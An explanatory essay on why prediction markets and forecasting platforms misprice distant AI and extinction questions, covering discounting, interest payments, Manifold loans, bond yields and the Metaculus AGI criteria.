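Contracts on unlikely events are priced too high and those on likely events too low, as the theory predicts. The bias was stronger in prices from more than 100 days before a market ended. Maresca puts the bias in these early prices at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, but this seems to misread the results. The 4.7 points is the gap between price and actual frequency at 20 cents across all markets, regardless of the time remaining. The 10.9% is how often political events priced at 20 cents happened, so the gap for those events was 9.1 points.

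On the later half of their markets, Page and Clemen tried a simple strategy for profiting from the bias, buying at prices above 50 cents and selling at prices below. It earned 9.55% on average for a trader who didn't mind waiting, but the profit disappeared for one who discounted future money at 25% a year. The bias can therefore persist even when people know about it, because trading against it may not be worth the wait.

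Markets with distant outcomes also give traders less information to work with, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of delay. But ignorance alone doesn't produce this pattern, since someone who knows very little can still give a 20% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. None of the markets lasted longer than 649 days. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's statistical model to two years, it implied a bias of more than 30 points at the extremes, which he considers implausible. The Intrade record is good evidence that a wait of several months distorts prices, but we can't use it to estimate how much a ten-year wait would distort them.

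### A simulation with language-model traders

Maresca tried to separate the effect of delay from the effect of ignorance by simulating a market. The ten traders in each session were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each with $10,000 in simulated money. Half were told they had a high tolerance for risk, and half a medium tolerance. Each trader saw 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%, so they all had good but slightly different information. They then traded for ten rounds.

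Maresca told the agents in some sessions that the event would resolve in four days, and in others that it would resolve in two years. After trading, the agents could invest any remaining cash. Over two years, a safe investment returned 8% and a risky one averaged 20%. In half of the sessions, market positions also earned interest at the safe rate. Maresca ran 100 sessions of each combination.

| Wait and interest | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market at the end |
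|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

The longer wait drove most of the money out of the market but added only 0.72 points to the error, before rounding. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the added error and brought back most of the money. Prices were also further from the agents' stated beliefs in the long markets without interest, which suggests the agents knew the price was wrong and chose not to correct it.

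The accuracy result is fragile. When Maresca measured the price as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, neither the effect of delay on the final price (p = 0.112) nor the benefit of interest was still statistically significant. He had also removed agents with a low tolerance for risk after pilot runs in which they hardly traded, which left the agents most willing to bet. Real traders choose among many markets, and those who bet on general AI may have to wait far longer than two years.

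The fall in participation is much larger and more convincing, and it matters even if prices stay accurate, because thin markets are easier to manipulate. A campaigner who wants the public to expect early AI would spend less to push up the price in a market holding 17% of traders' wealth than in one holding 62%.

### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can remove the opportunity cost by paying traders what they would have earned elsewhere. In the opening example, suppose the exchange pays 4% a year on the market value of each share, and the price stays at 60 cents. A buyer collects 2.4 cents a year for five years, which is worth about 11 cents today. The share was worth 49 cents without interest, so it is now worth 60 cents, and the no-trade band disappears.

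Kalshi began paying interest on 10 October 2024. *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced a rate of 4.05% on both cash and open positions, so customers could trade without giving up interest. By December 2026 the rate was 3.50%, and Kalshi paid it only to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a reward of 4% a year, which it said would "keep long-term pricing accurate", but it pays this only on certain markets. A list from March 2026 has thirteen, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AI.

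These rates compensate people who would otherwise keep their money in a savings account. Someone who would otherwise hold company shares that return 10% a year on average still loses by waiting. If all such traders believed the event had a 60% chance, they would not move a price between 37 and 75 cents without interest, or between 43 and 71 cents with interest at 3.5%. Interest paid on market value also falls when the price falls. If Nadia buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250 instead of the $500 she spent, even if she is eventually proved right.

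Antweiler's proposal would suit the shareholders better. He wants the market's operator to invest each trader's cash in a diversified portfolio that matches their attitude to risk, so that nobody has to leave the stock market to bet.

Page and Clemen point to a further cost that neither interest nor a portfolio would cover. A skilled trader who makes 2% on each of five quick bets in a row ends up more than 10% richer, but can't do this with money tied up in one slow bet. The traders best able to correct the price of a distant event may therefore give up the most by betting on it. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, yet the bias remained.

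### Manifold's loans and the fake markets

Manifold instead lent people their own stakes back. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes the version in which a user could each day borrow 1% of the mana still tied up in a bet, without interest, and repay it when the market resolved. The essay argues that such loans hardly help. Its example is a fair bet of M100 that pays after a week, made by someone who values mana 1% less for each day she has to wait. The bet is worth −M6.8 to her without loans and −M6.6 with them. With interest of 1% a day it would be worth −M0.07, because interest compensates her for waiting, whereas loans only change when she pays.

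The essay is right that loans can't remove the whole cost, but a one-week bet makes them look much worse than they are for questions about AI. A user has borrowed back only 7% of her stake after a week, but 97% after a year. For a trader who could otherwise earn 4% a year, uncapped loans on a five-year bet would shrink the range of prices at which she wouldn't trade from 49–67 cents to about 59–61 cents.

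*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) argues that loans also suit skilled traders, because they free staked mana for other bets within a fairly fixed time, no matter how far off the outcome is. The post recommends offering both loans and interest.

In January 2026 Manifold briefly paid interest on open positions. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) describes a rate of 5% a year, together with larger loans that cost 0.03% a day. Manifold soon withdrew the interest, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it, more often than the company had expected. The company also said that the restored daily loans made interest less necessary, that the same mana could promote the site in more exciting ways, and that it had found no payment method that was both simple and safe from abuse.

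The abuse was easy because anyone on Manifold can create a market. A user could open one on a question with a known answer, put M100,000 into the winning side and collect M5,000 a year without forecasting anything. Before the change, a commenter on the loans post had announced a plan to do this with a market called "resolves YES". Kalshi users can't do this because the exchange decides which markets to open.

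After the reversal, loans were again the main help for long-term bets, but Manifold capped each user's total borrowing at 100% of net worth and borrowing on any single market at 5%. A loan on a distant question now uses up credit the trader could have used elsewhere. One user pointed out that such a cap, without interest, pushes people towards markets that resolve soon. Another had reached the limit and could not take a bet with an expected return of more than 5% over three years. Borrowing at 0.03% a day would have cost at least 33% over that time.

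### Points that arrive late

Metaculus doesn't require a stake, so forecasters can answer questions about next month or 2050 without tying up money. Delay also doesn't change a forecaster's best report, as long as the score would arrive on the same day whichever answer is right. Waiting then reduces the value of every possible score by the same proportion, so the honest report still has the highest expected value.

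Her time is still limited. If she discounts points at 10% a year, an 80% forecast that would earn 28 points on average in twenty years is worth about 4 of today's points to her. She also learns sooner from the question about next month whether her methods work. A commenter on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* thinks this lack of feedback puts people off distant questions more than the financial cost does, and adds that Manifold may not exist in 2029.

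Delay distorts honest forecasts when a question can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end of its term. Suppose a question asks whether general AI will arrive within five years, and Nadia thinks there is a 30% chance it will arrive in exactly one year and no chance it will arrive later. She would receive her points four years sooner after a Yes than after a No. If she discounts points at 10% a year, each point is worth 1.46 times as much to her after a Yes, and her best report is 39% instead of 30%.

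### When the event changes what money is worth

The same calculation works whenever a reward is worth more after one answer than after the other. Let k be the value of a dollar to Nadia if general AI arrives, divided by its value to her if it doesn't. Suppose she believes the probability is p and buys a YES share at a price of x. If AI arrives, she gains 1 − x dollars, each worth k. If it doesn't, she loses x dollars, each worth 1. She breaks even when

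pk(1 − x) = (1 − p)x, so x = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

The table gives this price for a trader who believes 30%.

| Value of a dollar after AI arrives, relative to otherwise (k) | Most she will pay for a YES share |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 |
| 0.25 | $0.10 |
| 0.5 | $0.18 |
| 1 | $0.30 |
| 3 | $0.56 |

A proper scoring rule that pays in money has the same flaw. If a dollar will be worth a quarter as much to Nadia after AI arrives, she does best by reporting a 10% chance of arrival when she believes the chance is 30%. Karni and Safra proved that no scoring rule can solve this kind of problem unless its designer knows the forecaster's preferences.

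Delay leaves a gap between what buyers offer and what sellers accept, so an inactive market can be a sign that something is wrong. A change in the value of money need not reduce trading. If traders all believe the chance of AI arriving is 30%, and a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to them if it did (k = 0.25), they will agree on a price of about 10 cents, and the market can be as busy as any other. A reader would have to know k to work out the traders' belief from that price.

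The usual reason to expect a k below 1 is that an extra $100 will matter less if advanced AI makes everybody rich. For someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, becoming four times richer makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much. But if the world economy grew by 7.41% a year, the Metaculus forecast for five years after AGI, it would take about 19 years to become four times as large. Winnings paid on the day general AI arrives would therefore lose little of their value unless the winner saved them for many years.

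Other people have a k above 1. A programmer who expects AI to take her job will need money more if it arrives, so she may buy YES shares as insurance. With a k of 3, she would pay up to 56 cents for a share that she thinks has a 30% chance of paying out. Someone who also believes 30% but expects to grow rich from AI, and has a k of 0.25, would sell her that share for anything above 10 cents. They would trade even though they agree on the probability, because they expect AI to affect their finances differently.

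Antweiler designed his portfolio to deal with delay, but it could also help here. Suppose the market pays winners in units of a fund that owns a share of the whole economy. If AI makes both the fund and Nadia's other wealth four times as valuable, each unit brings her four times as many dollars, but each dollar matters a quarter as much to her, so k is 1 for a payment in units. This works only for someone whose finances rise and fall with the fund. It wouldn't work for the programmer, who may lose her salary while the fund gains value.

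### Markets on extinction

If AI kills everyone, money will be worth nothing, so k is 0 and a trader will pay nothing for a YES share in human extinction, whether she thinks the chance is 1% or 90%. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could still buy shares and hope to sell them later to more frightened people, but she can't profit from being right.

The price won't necessarily fall to zero, because it falls only if traders buy NO shares. A NO share pays $1 if humanity survives, and Nadia can use money only if humanity survives, so she values the share like a savings bond. If her savings account earns 4%, she will pay up to 82 cents for a share that pays out in five years. At that price, the market implies an 18% chance of extinction. If the exchange pays interest at the same rate, she will buy at higher prices and the implied chance falls towards zero. In both cases, it depends on interest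 rates and not on how likely she thinks extinction is.

Scoring doesn't reward honest forecasts of human extinction, because nobody receives a score if it happens. A Metaculus forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 20% can enter 0.1%, the lowest figure allowed, and score about 32 Baseline points more than she would for an honest forecast in every future where anyone receives a score. The 168 forecasters who put the chance of extinction five years after AGI at 1% had the same incentive to go lower, though many of them may have answered honestly anyway.

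Organisers can ask about smaller disasters that would leave winners and administrators alive, then use those forecasts to reason about the risk of extinction. They can also use reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so that forecasters get their reward while they can still spend it.

### A bet paid in advance

Two people who disagree about extinction can bet if the pessimist is paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 at once. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the bet's terms, the world has survived if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

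The stakes of $100 and $200 make it tempting to infer that Yudkowsky saw at least a 50% chance of doom, but he also had thirteen years' use of the money. If a dollar grows to β dollars over that time after inflation, and p is the chance of doom, the bet is a good deal for him when

(1 − p) × 200 < 100 × β, or p > 1 − β/2.

With a real return of 2% a year, he gains if he believes the chance of doom is above 35%. With 4%, the threshold is 17%. With 5.5%, he loses nothing even if he thinks there is no danger, because he has borrowed money at the going rate. If Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere, he gains if he puts the chance below 35%. Assuming both men wanted to make money, the bet therefore shows whether each man's estimate is above or below some threshold, but an outsider can't calculate that threshold without knowing what return each could get elsewhere.

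Money may not have been Yudkowsky's main motive. Caplan is known for winning his public bets, and he can win this one only if humanity survives, so Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to use Caplan's record to save the world.

Exchanges can't easily copy the arrangement. Caplan has to trust that Yudkowsky will be able and willing to pay in 2030. An exchange would normally remove this risk by holding Yudkowsky's $200 until then, but that would leave him no extra money to spend before the disaster, which is the only benefit he gets from the bet if he is right. A prepaid bet on extinction is an unsecured loan, so its size depends on how far the lender trusts the borrower. The pessimist also has to spend the money before the disaster to gain anything from it.

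### Interest rates as a forecast

People make a similar choice whenever they decide how much to save or borrow. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that one can therefore use real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years. If enough people thought either was likely, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher rates.

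In the simplest version of the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + (growth × g) + yearly risk of extinction

where g measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. For satisfaction that grows with the logarithm of spending, g is 1. With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2.5%. If people expected growth of 7.41%, it would be about 8.4%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth would make it 4.5%.

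When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument, the US government could borrow for thirty years at a real interest rate of roughly 1.5%. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly. They also reported that long-term real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, as should happen if the model is right.

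This method avoids several problems with betting. Bond markets are enormous, and nobody has to write resolution criteria. A person who expects extinction can borrow money and spend it now, so she doesn't have to survive to collect a reward.

Critics replied that bond prices can stay wrong because no investor profits by correcting them. If a company's shares are too cheap, a few well-informed funds can buy them, push up the price and gain when the company's profits turn out as they expected. But suppose Nadia is one of the few people who expect general AI by 2030. She can borrow and take longer holidays, which makes her better off but doesn't visibly affect the world's interest rates. She can also bet that long-term bonds will fall. If the real rate on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 3%, its price drops by about 25% and she makes a large profit. She makes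 that profit only if other investors come to share her view while money still matters to her. If they don't notice until AI arrives, her profit may come when everyone is rich, or not at all.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can answer that investors could profit once others change their minds, before transformative AI arrives, and that a fund with good reason to expect this shift would bet on it early. This is a fair reply if opinion shifts gradually over several years, because Nadia could take her profit along the way. It is weaker if most investors change their minds only in the last few months. Low interest rates in 2023 are therefore better evidence that few wealthy people expected transformative AI than that the best-informed people had considered the idea and rejected it.

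Later evidence has been hard to interpret. Thirty-year real interest rates in the United States rose to about 2.5% in 2025. The argument predicts a rise if investors come to take AI more seriously, but heavy government borrowing and tighter central bank policy also raise rates.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, tries to isolate the effect of AI by examining American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or come to think that extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, were less likely. It would be strange if more capable AI models had regularly had that effect, although investors might have expected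 even better ones. There were also few major releases, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks.

Some investors may also resemble the programmer who buys insurance. If new models make people more afraid of losing their wages, they will save more, which lowers interest rates even though they now expect advanced AI sooner.

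## Whether the question that pays is the question people care about

Bond investors can act on whatever they think AI will do to the economy, but Metaculus scores forecasters only on how and when a question resolves. An honest forecaster therefore reports when she expects the question to resolve, which may be much earlier or later than when she expects AGI to exist.

### Capability, test and ruling

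Suppose Nadia sees a 70% chance that some company will have a system able to meet every criterion of the general AI question by the end of 2030. Somebody also has to test that system, or its developers have to vouch for it, and she puts the chance of this at 60%. She then gives 80% to the people who settle the question accepting the evidence. If no capable system exists, she still allows a 5% chance that they will wrongly accept one that falls short. Her probability that the question resolves to a date before the end of 2030 is therefore

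0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 35%.

If she entered 70%, her expected Brier loss on a yes/no version of the question would rise from 0.23 to 0.35. A proper scoring rule penalises her for reporting her belief about the technology instead of her belief about the question.

Omar can reach the same forecast from very different beliefs.

| | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system exists by the end of 2030 | 70% | 40% |
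| If so, someone tests it or vouches for it | 60% | 90% |
| If so, the judges accept the evidence | 80% | 95% |
| If no capable system exists, the judges accept one anyway | 5% | 1% |
| Forecast for the question | 35% | 35% |

Anyone who saw only the two forecasts would think Nadia and Omar agreed about AI. Suppose a foundation offers to pay for a proper test every year, and both raise their estimates of the chance of a test to 95%. Nadia's forecast rises to 55% and Omar's to 37%, although AI hasn't advanced.

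Both Metaculus questions resolve to the date when the successful system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if the judges accept it years later. A test in 2032 could therefore resolve a question to 2030. But the date will be too late if the first capable system is never tested. If a company withdraws a capable 2030 model before anyone tests it, and the first model to pass a test appears in 2033, the question resolves to 2033.

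### What the two questions ask for

Metaculus originally titled the easier question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It acknowledged that AGI is hard to define, and set what it called an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question about machines matching people. Metaculus now calls a system that passes the question's tests "weakly general AI", but anyone who remembers the old title may still read the forecast as a date for AGI.

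| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
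| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on an SAT mathematics paper | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. For the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the system must also read images of the pages, and its developers must have used fewer than ten SAT exams to train it.

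In both cases a single "unified" system has to pass every test. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question and describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out a bundle of specialist programs, each good at one test.

### What AI systems had achieved by late 2026

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weakly general tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the game. The question requires a single model to pass all four tests, and his tally uses three models, but newer models should be able to do what those three did.

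Current models are clearly good enough at mathematics. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem. Data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than ten, and outsiders can't easily check. On a strict reading, a 2026 model might fail this criterion because its developers didn't filter that data. Current models can probably meet the Winograd criterion, whether or not GPT-3 did.

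Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest gap. The player has to explore a pyramid full of traps and collect keys to open doors. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, which correctly identified that it needed to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. That result is little evidence of what Astra can do. AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra may well be able to learn Montezuma's Revenge, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the split-second timing of a jump, because its puzzles wait for the player's next move.

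Specialised programs can explore the whole level, though slowly. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared two of them, neither of which could sit an SAT paper. They reached all 24 rooms in 60% and 62% of their runs, and the successful runs took medians of 43 million and 42 million frames respectively. At 60 frames a second, the 100 hours of play that the question allows is 21.6 million frames, so a typical successful run took about twice as long as allowed.

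Beating the level wouldn't be enough, because *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can finish it after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms. If a company announced that its model had completed the level, forecasters would still have to ask whether it had visited the other nine. They might also have to ask how the model did it. Suppose Astra wrote a specialised search program and used it to explore the pyramid. The judges could count this as one capable system using a tool, or as the kind of patchwork that the unified clause excludes.

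For the general AI question, assembling a model car with a robot is probably the hardest requirement. AGI Society lists published evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and notes that nobody has directly evaluated it on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Results in the listed fields would not show that Astra can assemble the car. Even a system that could do every office job would not resolve the question until somebody connected it to suitable robot hands and it built the car.

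The exam and programming tests look easier, but a system must score at least 75% in every subject. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that knew the subject perfectly would fail.

### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the organisers held it for the last time in 2019, without judges. Contrary to Mollick, the post argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four weakly general criteria, because it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike the questions on an SAT paper, a judge's questions can change in response to good answers.

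Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021 and was due to run until 2025, but administrators resolved it as Ambiguous after 33 days because the contest had ended. The weakly general AI question could stay open because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the silver prize. Somebody therefore has to decide how long such a test should last, how expert the judges should be and how often the machine has to fool them.

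Experimental results depend on these choices. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used a version in which a judge chats by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. In five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5, which had detailed instructions on the human character to play, for the real person 73% of the time. On Manifold, one trader called this strong evidence that AI would soon pass a full test. Another replied that the judges can't have been very good, since they would have done better by guessing at random. A result that far from 50% also suggests that judges could tell the two apart but drew the wrong conclusion, so they might improve with practice.

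In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit and followed Turing's instructions closely. Only one participant mistook the language model for a human, and they concluded that claims of a pass were premature. But they tested GPT-4, which was already an old model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a model in Finnish because the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which met the researchers' preset standard for a pass. With so few games, though, the result is also consistent with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time when they reach a verdict.

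A lenient judge could reasonably say that AI has met the weakly general criterion. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* pointed out that Turing's own prediction concerned five minutes of questioning. But *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models have passed the Turing test at all.

None of these results settles the two-hour test in the general AI question. Manifold's "AGI When?" has a similar requirement, and its page describes the criteria as "still in draft form". When a trader asked who was planning to hold the test, another answered that probably nobody was. A copy of the page from March 2026 shows that one trader had sold M163 of shares because he thought the market was fundamentally flawed. He thought it could pay only if someone ran the test and someone built a leading model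 that would pose as a person. Since AI companies train their models not to appear human, he expected this to delay an answer by years, whatever the models could do.

He may be overstating the second obstacle, because GPT-4.5 fooled its judges with only written instructions, not a specially built model. But passing as human for two hours against experts is harder, and a company has little to gain from advertising a model that deceives people so well. A very capable model might also give itself away by knowing too much. Another trader thought this was fair, because Turing had deliberately made the test harder for machines than it needed to be, so that a pass would leave no doubt.

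At least one Turing test has a date and an organiser. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a wager on Long Bets, a website for public bets, about whether a machine will pass a demanding version of the test by 2029. Traders on Manifold believed that Long Bets had committed to holding the test that year, although either man could concede without it.

### Who decides

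The general AI question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, when a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or when a committee decides by majority vote, whichever comes first. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him". Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The weakly general AI question uses such a committee only if people dispute whether a system qualifies.

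Two votes out of three are enough for a majority, so the author and one expert he has picked can settle a question that about 1,900 people have answered. Nothing suggests that he would abuse this power, but a forecaster who knows his opinions has an advantage unrelated to AI. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the decision to "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because of this, calling such experts biased. Another bet M500 on No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified clause.

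To resolve either Metaculus question by its own statement, a developer would have to say that its system can do the listed tasks. It would not have to mention AGI, and announcing AGI would not be enough. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society notes, neither man named a definition or a test.

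A market's creator can specify how it will resolve if nobody runs the test. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was a market on whether an AI system would beat Metaculus's crowd before 2026. If nobody had tried by the deadline, the market would resolve to its creator's probability that an existing system could do it with four months of one engineer's work. If he said 70%, each YES share would pay M0.70. He promised not to trade in the market. This fallback rule removes the need for a test, but traders then have to predict one person's opinion.

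### A lower quartile in the past

On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. The median was 3 September 2027. If the probability is spread evenly between those two dates, the crowd was giving about a 27% chance to dates that had already passed.

Forecasters could sensibly do this if they expected the judges to accept a past announcement. The question resolves to the date of the first public description, so someone who gave Astra a 27% chance of eventually qualifying should have put 27% on or near 3 September 2026. Brockman's claim alone would not be enough, but someone might later show that Astra could play the game and pass the other tests.

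Or many of the forecasts may be old. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of 28 December 2025. Anyone who entered that distribution and never updated it still assigns a 25% probability to arrival in 2025. The question had 1,663 forecasters at the time and about 1,800 in October 2026, so roughly nine in ten had probably made their first forecast at least fifteen months earlier. Under the usual 18-year limit, Metaculus wouldn't yet have withdrawn any of their forecasts for lack of updates.

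Some people were clearly still paying attention, since the lower quartile was nine months later than in July 2025 and the number of comments had risen from 565 to 682 in the year to October 2026. A few forgotten forecasts probably can't explain the quartile either. If Metaculus takes the median of its users' probabilities at each date, forecasts with about half of the total weight must have given at least a 25% probability to the period before 23 September.

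The best evidence that some forecasts are out of date comes from other questions. On the same day in October, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of 10 July 2026 for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes. That date had already passed, and a project that large would be hard to miss. Similarly, in December 2024, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, which asks about learning the game in under 30 minutes, had a lower quartile of 4 August 2024. Forecasters' failure to update is therefore the likelier explanation for much of the 27%, though some may well have had Astra in mind.

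The choice of explanation affects the rest of the forecast. A reader who is sure that no past system will count should discard the 27% and scale the rest up to 100%. If the probability is also spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile (1 November 2029), the median moves from September 2027 to about November 2028.

### The case for narrow questions

Defenders of these questions can reply that a website can't score forecasts of AGI until somebody says what would count as AGI. Without written criteria, people who disagreed about the date beforehand could still disagree about it after the event. A forecaster who objects to the model car criterion at least knows what would prove her forecast wrong.

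Traders argued over this on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. One defended a long Turing test, in which an AI expert questions the machine for hours and its human competitors have doctorates in science or engineering. He thought this was not very different from asking whether AI could do a remote worker's job, and he valued the test because so many people already used it as their standard. Another trader had bet on the market because it didn't depend on a Turing test. He preferred the remote-worker definition and expected the market to resolve Yes only once AGI was obvious to ordinary people. That standard is closer to what most people care about, but traders would have to guess when the market's creator would consider AGI obvious.

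Forecasts on several narrow questions can also set bounds on the probability of something broader. If AGI is harder to achieve than weakly general AI but easier than passing every test in the general AI question, its probability of arriving by any date should lie between the forecasts for those two. The crowd gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 8 November 2030 and weakly general AI more than 75%. That leaves a wide range for AGI, but the range is more informative than either forecast alone.

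The bracket works only if the order is right, and critics argue that it could be wrong in either direction. A system might transform the economy and still be unable to assemble a model car, so AGI would arrive before the general AI question resolved. Or the system that resolves the question may fall short of AGI, as traders on Manifold thought likely. Both questions also require a Turing test, which is a weakness because if nobody runs a convincing one, both forecasts will be later than the technology, and AGI could arrive before either date.

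Forecasts of when a machine will pass a Turing test may depend partly on whether someone is expected to hold the test. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked Metaculus users about the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, and they put the chance that a machine would pass at 85%. At the same time, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median forecast of 10 May 2029 and an upper quartile of October 2033, which implies only about a 54% chance by the end of 2029. Different people answered the two questions, and the rules of the tests differ, but part of the 31-point gap may exist because someone is expected to hold the test for the bet.

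## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Suppose Nadia gives an event a 10% chance and it happens. She may have been honest and unlucky, honest and careless, or dishonest. An observer can't tell which from one outcome, because about one in ten of the events that even a perfect forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen.

A long record is more useful. If 30% of the events to which Nadia gave a 10% chance happen, her probabilities for such events are too low, whatever the reason. A record can also reveal carelessness, if she repeats an error after earlier results have exposed it or revises her forecasts in a direction that anyone could have predicted. Dishonesty is harder to detect, because an observer has to know what she really believed. The experimenters in the urn study knew what people believed because they had told them the odds, but nobody has a separate measure of what forecasters believe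 about AI dates. The best available clue is whether the errors suit the forecaster's interests. For example, forecasts that are too early would suit a company that sells AI.

### Metaculus's resolved questions

Metaculus (2023) examined its own record in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. The analysis covers resolved questions about AI, of which 64 were yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 were about dates or quantities, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. The table gives the average Brier loss for the first group and the average continuous ranked probability score for the second, with each question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower is better for both.

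| Forecast | Yes/no questions | Date and quantity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Chance (50%, or a flat distribution) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction was a second combined forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%.

An earlier critic had calculated a Brier loss of 0.237 from a smaller set of the yes/no questions and called the crowd's performance "near chance". The crowd's loss of 0.207 is better than that, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who knows that an event has exactly a 29% chance still expects to lose 0.29 × 0.71, or 0.206. The crowd's score could therefore come from good forecasts on hard questions or poor forecasts on easier ones. Metaculus simulated the 64 questions assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and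 the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore consistent with a well-calibrated crowd, but 64 questions are too few to show that the crowd was well calibrated.

The result for dates and quantities is stronger. The crowd beat a flat distribution by a margin that luck alone would produce less than one time in a thousand. But a flat distribution is easy to beat, and Peter Mühlbacher, a co-author of the study, said in the discussion that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst.

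Neither score shows whether the crowd expected faster or slower AI progress than actually occurred. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, from July 2021, found overconfidence, with surprises in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined a tournament with prize money, in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. It found no bias overall, but AI systems improved faster than forecasters expected on benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected.

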